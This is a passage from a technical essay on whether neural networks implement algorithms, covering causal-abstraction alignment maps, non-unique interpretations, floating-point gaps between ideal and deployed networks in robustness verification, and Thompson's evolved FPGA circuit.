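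Two of the assumptions matter most. The first, injectivity, requires that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. The second, surjectivity, requires that for every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network output that answer without a tie.

The remaining assumptions are milder. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text and digital images are. The network must be deep and wide enough to provide a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one spare unit in every layer. The network must also already perform the task, so "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. The theorem does not apply, for example, to a network that compares shapes and an algorithm that sorts numbers.

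Injectivity is plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights are injective with probability one, if the arithmetic is exact. They also ran a small trained network on 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations. Reachability can fail in theory, because some language models may be unable to output certain tokens whatever their activations. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

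If a layer has discarded information, no map can recover it. In the thirteen-variable network from the previous section, for example, the first layer contains only zeros for both (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,0,0). A rival algorithm might store the first shape and later compare it with the second. If an experimenter sets the stored shape to 1, this algorithm outputs "yes" for (1,1,0,0), because the first pair still matches, and "no" for (0,0,0,0), because the first pair no longer matches. But the network's first layer is identical for both inputs, so any swap there must have the same result for both. This rules out the rival algorithm in every layer after the input.

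### How the proof works

The proof constructs a map that itself carries out the algorithm's computation. The example is a network that performs the matching task but, unlike the thirteen-variable network, represents all 16 inputs differently in every layer. Each input's label is its value as a binary number, so (1,1,0,1) is 13 and (1,1,0,0) is 12. The construction for one layer is as follows.

1. Reserve one coordinate of the recoded activations for B1 ("the first pair matches") and another for B2 ("the second pair matches"), and leave a third one spare.
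2. Write the input's number into every coordinate. Input 13 becomes (13, 13, 13) and input 12 becomes (12, 12, 12). This is possible because the layer keeps the inputs distinct. An infinite but countable set of inputs causes no difficulty, since a real-valued coordinate has uncountably many values to use as labels.
3. Read each variable from a table. The label 13 in the first coordinate means that B1 is 1, because the first pair of input 13 matches.
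4. Consider a swap. Copying the B2 coordinate from input 12 into the run on input 13 gives (13, 12, 13). No ordinary run produces such a mixture, so the map's designer can choose which activations it stands for. According to the table, B1 and B2 are now both 1, and the algorithm answers "yes". The designer therefore assigns the mixture to some activations that make the rest of the network output "yes".

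Reachability guarantees that such activations exist. There are uncountably many of them, because a small enough change to them doesn't change the answer. Every mixture can therefore be assigned its own activations, which keeps the map reversible. Repeating the construction layer by layer completes the proof.

This construction works even if the network never checks the pairs separately. The network needs only distinguishable activations for its inputs, and activations somewhere that lead to "yes" and others that lead to "no". The person who builds the map works out in advance what the algorithm would answer for each mixture, so a perfect score reflects that person's knowledge of the algorithm, much as the rock's sequence of states reflected a definition someone had chosen to fit.

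### Whether finite precision blocks the theorem

The proof depends on real numbers for both its labels and its supply of unused activations. Both are finite on any digital machine. A 32-bit number has at most about 4.3 billion values, while a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10^47 possible ten-token inputs, so one 32-bit coordinate can't label them all. Rounding may also give two inputs the same activations, which would violate injectivity. The theorem therefore applies to ideal networks and does not automatically carry over to deployed ones.

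This limitation gives less protection than one might hope. In the matching example, three coordinates with 16 labels each allow 4,096 combinations, of which 4,080 are mixtures. Four 32-bit units have roughly 10^38 possible settings, so every mixture can have its own setting, provided enough settings lead to each answer. For larger sets of inputs, the map could spread each label over a group of coordinates, since a hundred 16-bit coordinates can hold more than 10^480 different labels. Finite precision therefore replaces a guarantee about all inputs with a requirement that there be enough settings, and a wide network will probably meet that requirement for any set of inputs that researchers can test.

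Numerical precision did affect the search for maps in practice. For the two smallest language models in their study, Sutter and colleagues had to use 64-bit numbers and a higher learning rate to make the maps' training converge.

### What flexible maps achieve in practice

An existence proof doesn't provide a way to find the map, so Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search with a more flexible map, a reversible neural network, in place of the rotation. The network can recode activations in complicated ways and still recover the originals exactly. Adding layers makes the map more powerful.

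The first experiments used the three-layer network for the matching task. With rotations, the algorithm that checks both pairs fit the early layers well and the third layer much worse, as earlier researchers had found. This difference, which could be read as the two relations being present early on and then merging into an answer, disappeared with a ten-layer reversible map, and accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy. The earlier failure of rotations on small random networks is therefore reassuring about rotations, but not about alignment search in general.

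The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from different stages of training. The task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or second person named is the giver, and it outputs the other name. The experiments covered four model sizes, from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task, but the flexible maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

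The proof explains how a model that can't do the task can still match the algorithm perfectly. A swap creates a mixture that doesn't occur in ordinary runs, and the map can assign that mixture to activations that happen to produce the right name. Without a swap, encoding and decoding cancel out, so the model still gives its wrong answer. Interchange intervention accuracy measures only the runs with swaps, so researchers should always report the model's ordinary accuracy beside it.

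The checkpoints also show that simpler maps work better as training proceeds. The largest model started to perform the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including the one before any training. Maps with one or two layers reached that accuracy later in training. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's. Simpler maps also improved steadily during training in the small matching network. This is some evidence that training organises the activations in line with the algorithm, although a perfect score from a powerful map is not evidence of this.

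### How hard the maps are to find

Geiger, Harding and Icard read these experiments differently. They write that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the necessary interventions, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. Their description is accurate for some of the experiments and wrong for others.

| Network | Algorithm | Result with flexible maps |
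|---|---|---|
| Trained matching network | Checks both pairs, or only the first pair separately | Close to perfect in every layer |
| Trained matching network | Stores the first object's identity | About 50%, no better than chance |
| Random matching network | Checks both pairs | Over 80% |
| Random language models, with the same names in training and testing | Tracks who gives to whom | 100% |
| Random 410-million-weight model, with new names in testing | Tracks who gives to whom | No alignment found |
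| Trained 410-million-weight model, with new names in testing | Tracks who gives to whom | Perfect |

The second row shows the difficulty most clearly. The theorem guarantees a map for that algorithm if its assumptions hold, and the network seemed to keep its inputs distinct. But when the map was trained on 1,280,000 examples, its accuracy never rose above 55% even on those examples. With 1,000 training examples it exceeded 99% on them, which suggests that the map could memorise a small table but lacked the capacity for a large one. Sutter and colleagues also found that activations for inputs with the same two relations lay very close together, which makes it harder for a map to distinguish the individual objects.

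Successful maps were also sometimes hard to train. In one run on a random language model, the training loss stayed flat for about two thousand steps before dropping suddenly. Of five versions of the largest model trained from different random starts, one learned the task, but even the flexible maps failed on it, probably because the map's training went badly. Still, maps succeeded too often for the difficulty of training them to serve as a general defence. It protects against algorithms that need information the network has nearly discarded, and against maps that must work for unfamiliar names.

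### Many explanations without flexible maps

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a similar problem without using powerful maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a program to enumerate possible explanations instead of searching for a good one.

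They used both of the common strategies. The first looks for a circuit, a subset of units and connections that performs the task on its own, and then interprets its parts. The network contained 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each had on average 535.8 consistent readings of its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. The second strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for units that play the roles of its variables. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. These alignments assigned ranges of activation in chosen units to 0 or 1, without using a rotation or reversible network.

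As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Location is a separate question from the choice of algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents a variable, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even a fixed pair of models can have several alignment maps. But the two XOR algorithms do conflict, since both passed the same test in the same network.

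XOR also allows unusually many explanations. Apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, it has only four input combinations, so each unit's behaviour is compatible with many logic gates. The number of explanations fell as they trained networks on more functions at once, at least up to four. Richer behaviour therefore seems to narrow the choice, though perhaps not to a single explanation. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

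### Restricting the maps to linear ones

The most common response is to permit only rotations and other linear maps. This is partly for convenience, but also because a layer begins by multiplying its incoming activations by a table of weights, so it can undo a linear recoding in one step. The next layer can therefore probably use any variable that a linear map can recover, whereas the original network may never extract a variable that takes a ten-layer network to recover.

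Linear maps also did well in a test where the researchers knew the right answer. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to decide whether pairs one and two both match or pairs two and three both match. One algorithm evaluates the two halves of this rule separately. Another, which always gives the same answer, checks whether pair two matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does. The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's intermediate values in its second layer. With linear maps, the first algorithm scored perfectly in that layer and the second scored about 75%. In a network trained on the second algorithm, the second scored perfectly and the first about 65%. With flexible maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks.

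This is good evidence that flexible maps can't distinguish the algorithms. It is weaker evidence that the maps should be linear, because the researchers had trained the networks to store each value in its own group of units, where a linear map was bound to find it. A fairer test would also include networks trained to run the algorithms in a non-linear code, and check which maps recover them.

Networks sometimes use non-linear codes. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues, that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks represented each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded the symbol's identity and whose magnitude encoded its position in the sequence, then added the vectors together. No linear map can separate the sum into one variable per position. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that large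 pretrained language models represent non-linearly.

Part of this disagreement is about what the word "linear" means. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as a non-linear representation, while Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the same study as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension. The second reading is more useful for alignment search, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle and a swap can then replace both coordinates in that plane together.

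A more serious difficulty is that linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that under certain conditions a linear map links causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for, and its experiments show that linear maps do find these "parasites". More expressive maps make this more likely. In one task, combining a rotation with a further linear map created a spurious route through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether its verb was singular or plural. The intended variable may still exist elsewhere in a non-linear form, so the paper recommends harder tasks, and more expressive maps where simple ones fail. Together with the XOR results, this means that restricting the maps to linear ones removes the theorem's guarantee of triviality but does not guarantee a unique or correct answer.

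### Preferring simple maps

One could permit maps of any complexity and prefer the simplest that works. Interpretability researchers have had this debate before about probes, small models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself, in which case its success doesn't show that the network had computed it. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as testing whether the probe could learn arbitrary labels equally well, or plotting its accuracy against its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these settled the debate, and causal abstraction now faces the same trade-off with no principled way to resolve it.

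Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, the circuit with the fewest parts, but found that this did not narrow the candidates to one. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

Comparing a map's scores on trained and untrained networks is probably a better way to account for its complexity than setting a fixed limit. An eight-layer map scored about the same on the largest Pythia model before and after training, so its score is no evidence of what the model learned. The linear map's score rose as the model learned the task, and that rise needs an explanation. Researchers could report the difference between trained and untrained scores for maps of increasing complexity, and distrust any map for which it vanishes. This control can expose a map that performs the whole computation itself, but it can't by itself decide between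 two algorithms that both fit a trained network better than a random one.

### Requiring predictions about new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their minimal notion of implementation. They also see a constructive use for the theorem, because its proof shows how to control a network through the variables of any suitable algorithm. Méloux and colleagues discuss the similarly pragmatic position that incompatible explanations are all acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics are a precedent, since they posit different underlying entities but predict the same observations.

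The appeal to control is less convincing when the map comes from the proof, because whoever builds the map must already know the algorithm's answer for every mixture. Someone with such a map can make the network output "yes" on demand, but learns nothing about how the network decides when nobody intervenes.

For this reason Geiger, Harding and Icard require more of a good explanation than of an implementation. Researchers observe only a small sample of a model's behaviour and want to predict what it will do in other cases, including after further training. The three doubt that an alignment foreign to the network's workings will help with this, and the experiment with new names supports them. When the test sentences contained names that were not used to train the map, alignment with the random model failed, while the trained model still gave a perfect score with a flexible map and a fairly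 high one with a linear map. The test therefore distinguished the two models without any limit on the map's complexity.

The new inputs must differ in kind from those used to fit the map. Sutter and colleagues measured all their main results on held-out examples, but these only put familiar names in new sentences. The flexible maps passed because a map can learn a table of names and apply it to any sentence that uses them.

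Even a demanding test of this sort has so far distinguished a trained network from an untrained one, which is easier than distinguishing two algorithms in the same trained network. The two algorithms for the three-pair rule agree on every possible input, so correct predictions about ordinary behaviour favour neither. Further training might reveal a difference. Suppose an experimenter changes the rule to "pair one matches, or pairs two and three both match". A network that evaluates the two halves of the old rule separately needs to change only the first half. A network that records whether pair two matches and whether at least one other pair does has to replace the second variable, because it doesn't specify which other pair matched. If linear maps predicted which networks adapt faster and flexible maps did not, that would be a reason to prefer linear maps. The opposite result would count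 against them.

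## The case that the running system is what must be described

The dispute over alignment maps is about the step from a network's weights to an algorithm, and both sides usually treat the network as a set of equations. Some researchers object that nobody deploys this idealized network. They argue that explaining or guaranteeing a system's behaviour requires describing the system that actually runs.

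The objection goes back at least to the late 1980s, when computer scientists argued bitterly over whether anyone could prove that an ordinary program works. Most of what they concluded about proofs and machines also applies to trained networks, but one of the best defences of such proofs does not.

### Fetzer's argument

Program verification is the attempt to prove that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1969 that programming is an exact science, in which one can in principle deduce everything a program will do from its text. Ten years later De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected on social grounds, arguing that mathematicians read and check each other's proofs, but hardly anyone wants to read a long, boring proof about software.

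In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argues that the idea of verifying a program depends on an equivocation between algorithms and running programs. An algorithm is a logical structure that one can prove things about, but a program running on a physical machine is part of a causal process, and nobody can know how a physical machine will behave without observing it. For example, someone can prove that the schoolbook method of addition always gives the right sum, but has to press the keys to find out whether a particular calculator does. Fetzer concludes that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

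Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989). They said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee, and that he had overlooked work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that he was criticizing Hoare's own account, and that compilers, operating systems and hardware are physical systems too. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but can't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is never conclusive. Verifying more layers of a machine can't make verification of the whole machine conclusive, because the last layer is always physical.

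### Theorems about models

The most convincing reply accepts Fetzer's distinction but denies that it makes proofs pointless. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, treats program verification as applied mathematics. A theorem about a program is about a mathematical model of a computer, and it holds for the real computer to the extent that the model fits. Barwise calls confusing the model with the computer the "Fallacy of Identification". Nobody can prove that a model fits, but the same is true in physics, and models of computers are better than most because people designed the machines. Barwise worries more about models of users and surroundings, which are much harder to get right.

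McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, lists what can still go wrong with a verified program. The machine may fail, its manual may describe it incorrectly, the compiler or verifier may contain a mistake, or the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. McCarthy adds that we would be much better off if machine error were the usual reason programs fail.

Engineers have since verified real systems, and they still test them. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, cites seL4, an operating system kernel whose functions are all verified. Its developers test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, properties such as speed, and whether the verified functions are the ones people wanted. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing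 altogether, and points out that testing is a poor substitute for proof. An experienced motorist can learn a lot from a short drive about how a car will handle on a hill, but a program may run well for years and then fail on one exact combination of inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* now treats correctness as a mathematical matter at the upper levels of description and an empirical one where a physical machine is involved, which is roughly where Fetzer drew the line.

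The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that Barwise's article had quoted Hoare's remark about exact science without the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" is ambiguous. If it means the physical surroundings in which a program runs, Fetzer is right that deduction can't apply to them. If it means a mathematical description of those surroundings, deduction is possible, but its value depends on the description. This matters for neural networks because proofs about them have mostly left out the environment in both senses.

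### Why the usual defence does not carry over

Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what a machine executes, and accuses Fetzer of conflating them. Hähnle's example is a short Java procedure that takes a whole number i and returns i + 1. With mathematical integers, it always does so. But Java's standard integers have 32 bits and stop at 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that number gives −2,147,483,648. The description "always returns i + 1" is therefore strictly false of the code, yet many verification tools let users choose it because it is far simpler and correct for the numbers the procedure will normally receive. The appropriate description depends on the application.

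Hähnle argues that the gap between program and code rarely matters in practice, because compiling and running a program is automatic and introduces very few errors. This answers Fetzer's worry about malfunctioning machines well, but it works poorly for neural networks, where the gap doesn't come from errors. Two processors can both follow the floating-point standard and still return different outputs for the same weights and input, because they add the same numbers in different orders. Java has a rule for what happens at the top of its range, but a network's equations don't specify the order of additions, since the order makes no difference in arithmetic on real numbers.

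### The ideal network and the deployed network

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the two objects separate symbols. The ideal network is a function

f(x; θ)

where x is the input and θ (theta) stands for all the weights. The deployed network is

r(x; θ, E)

where E is the environment. E covers the number format and rounding rule, the hardware, the software with its optimisations, and the order of operations. If the order can change from one run to the next, as it often does when a processor works on many sums in parallel, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all outputs that have some chance of occurring.

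The ideal network's function f accepts any real numbers as input, while the deployed network's function r accepts only those its format can represent. The format may also be unable to represent the weights exactly. In the 8-bit floating-point formats that some recent chips use, for example, the 0.99 in the thirteen-variable matching network rounds to 1, so r outputs "yes" for every input and fails at the task f performs. Szász and colleagues note that even when the format can represent every weight, r gives the same output as f only in the rare cases where every intermediate result is also representable.

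Most work on this difference concerns robustness, the property that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. A robustness verifier takes an input, such as an image, and a distance ε, and tries to prove that the network assigns every input within that distance to the same class. For the ideal network, it must show that the score of the chosen class never falls below any other score for any real-valued input in the region. For the deployed network, it must show this for every representable input in the region and every output in the set r(x; θ, E). A verifier is sound if everything it declares true is true, so it may be sound for f without being sound for r.

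### An early warning

Jia and Rinard (2020) had already found, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that verified networks could fail when they ran. They remark that a network is not specified to the last bit until someone picks an implementation. They picked five ways of computing a layer in the machine-learning library PyTorch, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. Each had its own pattern of rounding errors.

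Jia and Rinard also changed a single pixel by less than a millionth and watched the outputs. No unit switched on or off, so the ideal network's outputs would have changed linearly, but the real outputs varied irregularly. For each implementation, they then searched for pairs of images where the verifier had declared the first safe, but the running network put the second in a different class even though it was within the permitted distance of the first. They found such pairs for networks trained on handwritten digits and on small photographs.

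Such images exist however small the rounding errors are. The ideal network's scores change continuously with the input, so if some images pass the robustness test and others fail, some images in between must pass by less than the rounding error. These borderline images may be rare, but they are still a serious problem for a guarantee because an attacker can search for them.

Szász and colleagues point out that the attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision. That leaves open whether matching the precision would be enough.

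### Sound for one network and not for the other

Szász and colleagues prove that it isn't, and a sum of four numbers shows why. In exact arithmetic, 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 is 2. A verifier can bound such a sum with interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit at each step, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up whenever the format can't represent them exactly. The table gives the results for two orders of addition in 32-bit floating point.

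| Order of the sum | Running total on the machine | Result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 | 2, then 2^24 + 2, then 2 | 2 | 2 to 2 |
| 2^24 + 1 + 1 − 2^24 | 2^24, then 2^24, then 0 | 0 | 0 to 4 |

In the first order, every step is exact, so the interval never widens. In the second, the machine rounds 2^24 + 1 down, and the interval widens to cover the representable numbers on both sides. Both intervals contain the exact answer, so a verifier that uses either order is sound for f. But a verifier that follows the first order gives 2 as the only possible result, while a machine that adds in the second order returns 0. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it would only bound f more precisely.

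Interval bounds always contain the exact value, whichever order the verifier uses, but they are certain to contain the lowest value the machine can return only if the verifier follows an order that produces it. The same holds for the highest value. Simple rules for finding that order, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always work. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method solves every case. More sophisticated verifiers track formulas instead of intervals, but for a plain sum their calculations reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly looser version of it, so the same problem arises.

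They also tested eight well-known verifiers, and each failed on at least one network whose behaviour depended on the environment. The researchers built these networks for the test, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar. A verifier's developers could reply that their tool bounds f correctly, which is all many developers set out to do. Even so, a proof about f doesn't cover the network as it runs, so it gives little protection if someone else supplies the network and knows where it will run. A proof built from an interpretation of the weights has the same limitation unless it also takes the environment into account.

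### Verifying the code itself

The most direct response is to verify the software rather than the equations it computes. Tools for checking ordinary programs already reason about floating-point numbers bit by bit, so in principle they can handle r. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested how well these tools work on neural networks in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

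One of their examples is SoftSign, a simple activation function, x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. For x = 15 the result is 0.9375, but for the slightly larger input 15.00000286 it is 0.93749994. The divisor is now just above 16, where representable numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below it, and it rounds up by enough to lower the result. A proof that relied on SoftSign never decreasing would hold for f but not for r.

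Manino and colleagues compiled 912 C programs with known correct verdicts, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and ran eight software verifiers on them. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. They have improved, partly because an earlier version of the benchmark gave their developers problems to work on, but the networks they can check are still far smaller than a language model.

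The approach also needs its own assumptions. C programs call a math library for functions such as tanh, and the exact results depend on the machine's library. Manino and colleagues therefore supplied explicit code for these functions, which made little difference to the scores. The common file formats for exchanging networks don't record enough detail to determine these results. A proof about C code holds for the machine that runs that code, so it establishes little about a graphics processor that runs other routines.

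### Certificates that allow for rounding

Another approach keeps the ideal network and adds a limit on how far the deployed one can stray from it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, starts from a quick robustness test. Let m be the margin, the gap between the winning class's score and a competitor's. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change, so that moving the input by a distance ε changes the margin by at most L·ε. If

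m > L·ε

for every competing class, no input within ε can change the answer.

The reasoning is valid for f, but r has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The test leaves some margin for error, since L usually overstates how sensitive the network is. Murray checked whether this margin absorbs the rounding, using a formally verified certifier and three image classifiers. A search over all 32-bit inputs found false certificates for all three classifiers, at distances of around a ten-millionth to a millionth. A search at the distances people normally use found none, but it covered only genuine test images and neighbours with ordinary pixel values.

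The second search supports studying normally trained networks through their equations, but it offers less of a guarantee, because the certifier never checks whether the rounding errors are small. When Murray altered the weights to magnify those errors, the digit classifier's accuracy hardly changed (98.33%, down from 98.40%), and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the similarly altered photograph classifier, the number was 370, or 7.9% of its certificates.

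Murray's remedy takes three steps. The deployed margin at a nearby input can't be lower than the ideal margin there by more than some error E_ball. The ideal margin there can't be lower than the ideal margin at the original input by more than L·ε. And the ideal margin at the original input can't be lower than the margin the machine actually reported by more than some error E_ctr. The certificate is therefore valid for the deployed network if

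reported margin − L·ε − E_ctr − E_ball > 0.

For example, if the reported margin is 1.0 and L·ε is 0.9, the input passes when the two errors are 0.04 each and fails when they are 0.06 each.

To limit the errors, Murray uses a standard result about sums of n products. If one operation is off by at most a fraction u, then (very small numbers aside) the whole sum is off by at most

(1 + u)^n − 1

times the total of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of the additions. There is no need to look for the worst order, which is the step that Szász and colleagues suspect is intractable. The price is a loose bound. For the sum in the table it comes to about 8, so the result is certain to lie between −6 and 10. This covers every order, but it is a wide range for an answer of 2.

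The effect of this looseness depends on the task. The table shows the share of test inputs that each version of the check certified in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the measurements to tighten the bounds.

| Classifier | Real arithmetic assumed | Rounding allowed for | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
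| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The photograph classifier loses 27 percentage points, while the 62-class character classifier, which has the same architecture, loses only about one. Murray attributes the difference to the inputs, which are much larger for the photographs relative to the distance in the certificate. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. For the photograph classifier's first layer, which has 3,072 inputs, the formula allows an error of about 0.02% in 32-bit arithmetic and about 350% in 16-bit.

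The method assumes that the machine rounds every operation to the nearest representable number, in a known format. It covers plain feed-forward networks with activation functions that a computer can evaluate exactly, such as ReLU, which excludes sigmoid, tanh, and language models. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. McCarthy's worry about a faulty verifier therefore still applies.

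Murray calls ERAN the only other public verifier that is sound for floating point on networks of this size. But ERAN's GPU version implements DeepPoly, one of the methods that Szász and colleagues found to fail. Whether a tool counts as sound for floating point therefore seems to depend on which environments one expects it to cover.

Murray's certificate is probably the best available answer to the complaint that the ideal network f is a fiction. Murray reasons about f and uses only one fact about the deployed network r, a bound on how far it deviates from f. An algorithm attributed to f could extend to deployed networks in the same way, provided that the activations representing different values of its variables are further apart than rounding can move them. So needing a claim about r doesn't by itself make f the wrong thing to study, although someone has to supply the bound.

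### Changing the arithmetic or fixing the environment

Designers can also choose arithmetic in which the order of addition makes no difference. Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole number of equal steps, such as thousandths, so adding two numbers is ordinary integer addition and involves no rounding. With 32-bit integers, 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 is 2 in every order. Jia and Rinard recommended networks of this kind, and Szász and colleagues cite work by Lohar and colleagues in which the rounding error has a known limit, so the deployed network can be verified. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the designer can decide where it happens. The totals must stay within the format's range, or the network has the same problem as Hähnle's Java procedure. Converting a trained network also changes its weights, so the proof applies to the converted network, not the original.

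The last option is to keep floating point and hold the environment constant. Interval bounds are sound for r if the machine always adds in the same known order and the bounds follow that order, with the same precision and rounding rule. Szász and colleagues expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions like these, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation. But the order depends on the hardware, the memory size, the numerical library, the framework and its optimisations, and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). Anyone who wants the guarantee must know all of these and keep them fixed. A company that serves the same weights on four makes of chip would need a separate proof for each, and a routine software update could invalidate any of them.

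## The case that some learned computations belong to one physical device

A digital network's weights can be loaded onto another chip, where the network usually behaves much as before, though the last few digits of its results may differ. Some learning systems depend more on their hardware. They are trained by testing and adjusting the settings of a physical device, and settings that work on that device may fail on another of the same design. If the settings work on only one device, it is hard to see what algorithm could exist apart from the hardware.

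### A circuit evolved on one chip

The classic example comes from Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, who in the 1990s let a computer program search for a circuit instead of designing one himself. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a 10 × 10 corner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in a memory. Each cell could compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits configured all 100 cells.

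The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal takes a few nanoseconds to pass through a cell, roughly a hundred thousand times shorter than the periods the circuit had to tell apart.

The search began with 50 random bit strings. A program loaded each string onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. The program kept the best string and made 49 new ones by recombining and mutating strings, favouring those with high scores. Because the search never used a simulation, anything the silicon did could affect a score. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input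 to its output. By generation 3,500, its output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100.

Thompson then traced the wires to find which cells mattered. Only about half of the cells and connections had any path to the output. Next, a program fixed the output of one randomly chosen cell after another at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells had to stay free, and several of these had no connected path to the output. In one case, fixing the cell's logical function severely disrupted the circuit even though its result wasn't routed anywhere, although two active connections did pass through the cell. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

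The circuit's wiring diagram predicts that fixing the output of an unconnected cell will change nothing, so the result of this intervention counts against the diagram as a causal model. The diagram treats each cell as a logic gate, but a gate is a group of transistors that behaves digitally only under certain conditions. Designers maintain those conditions, but the search did not select for them.

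The circuit also depended on temperature. At about 31°C, close to the temperature during the search, it separated the two tones by a wide margin. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit could measure time only by the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

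Thompson also loaded the last generation of circuits onto a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, so it had adapted to its original location but still worked fairly well in the new one. Another circuit from that generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

The same circuit can run differently on two chips of the same model, even if it wasn't evolved. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter built a simple oscillator by hand and loaded identical bits onto four FPGAs of the same modern model. The oscillator ran at a different frequency on each chip, from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%.

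### Mortal computation

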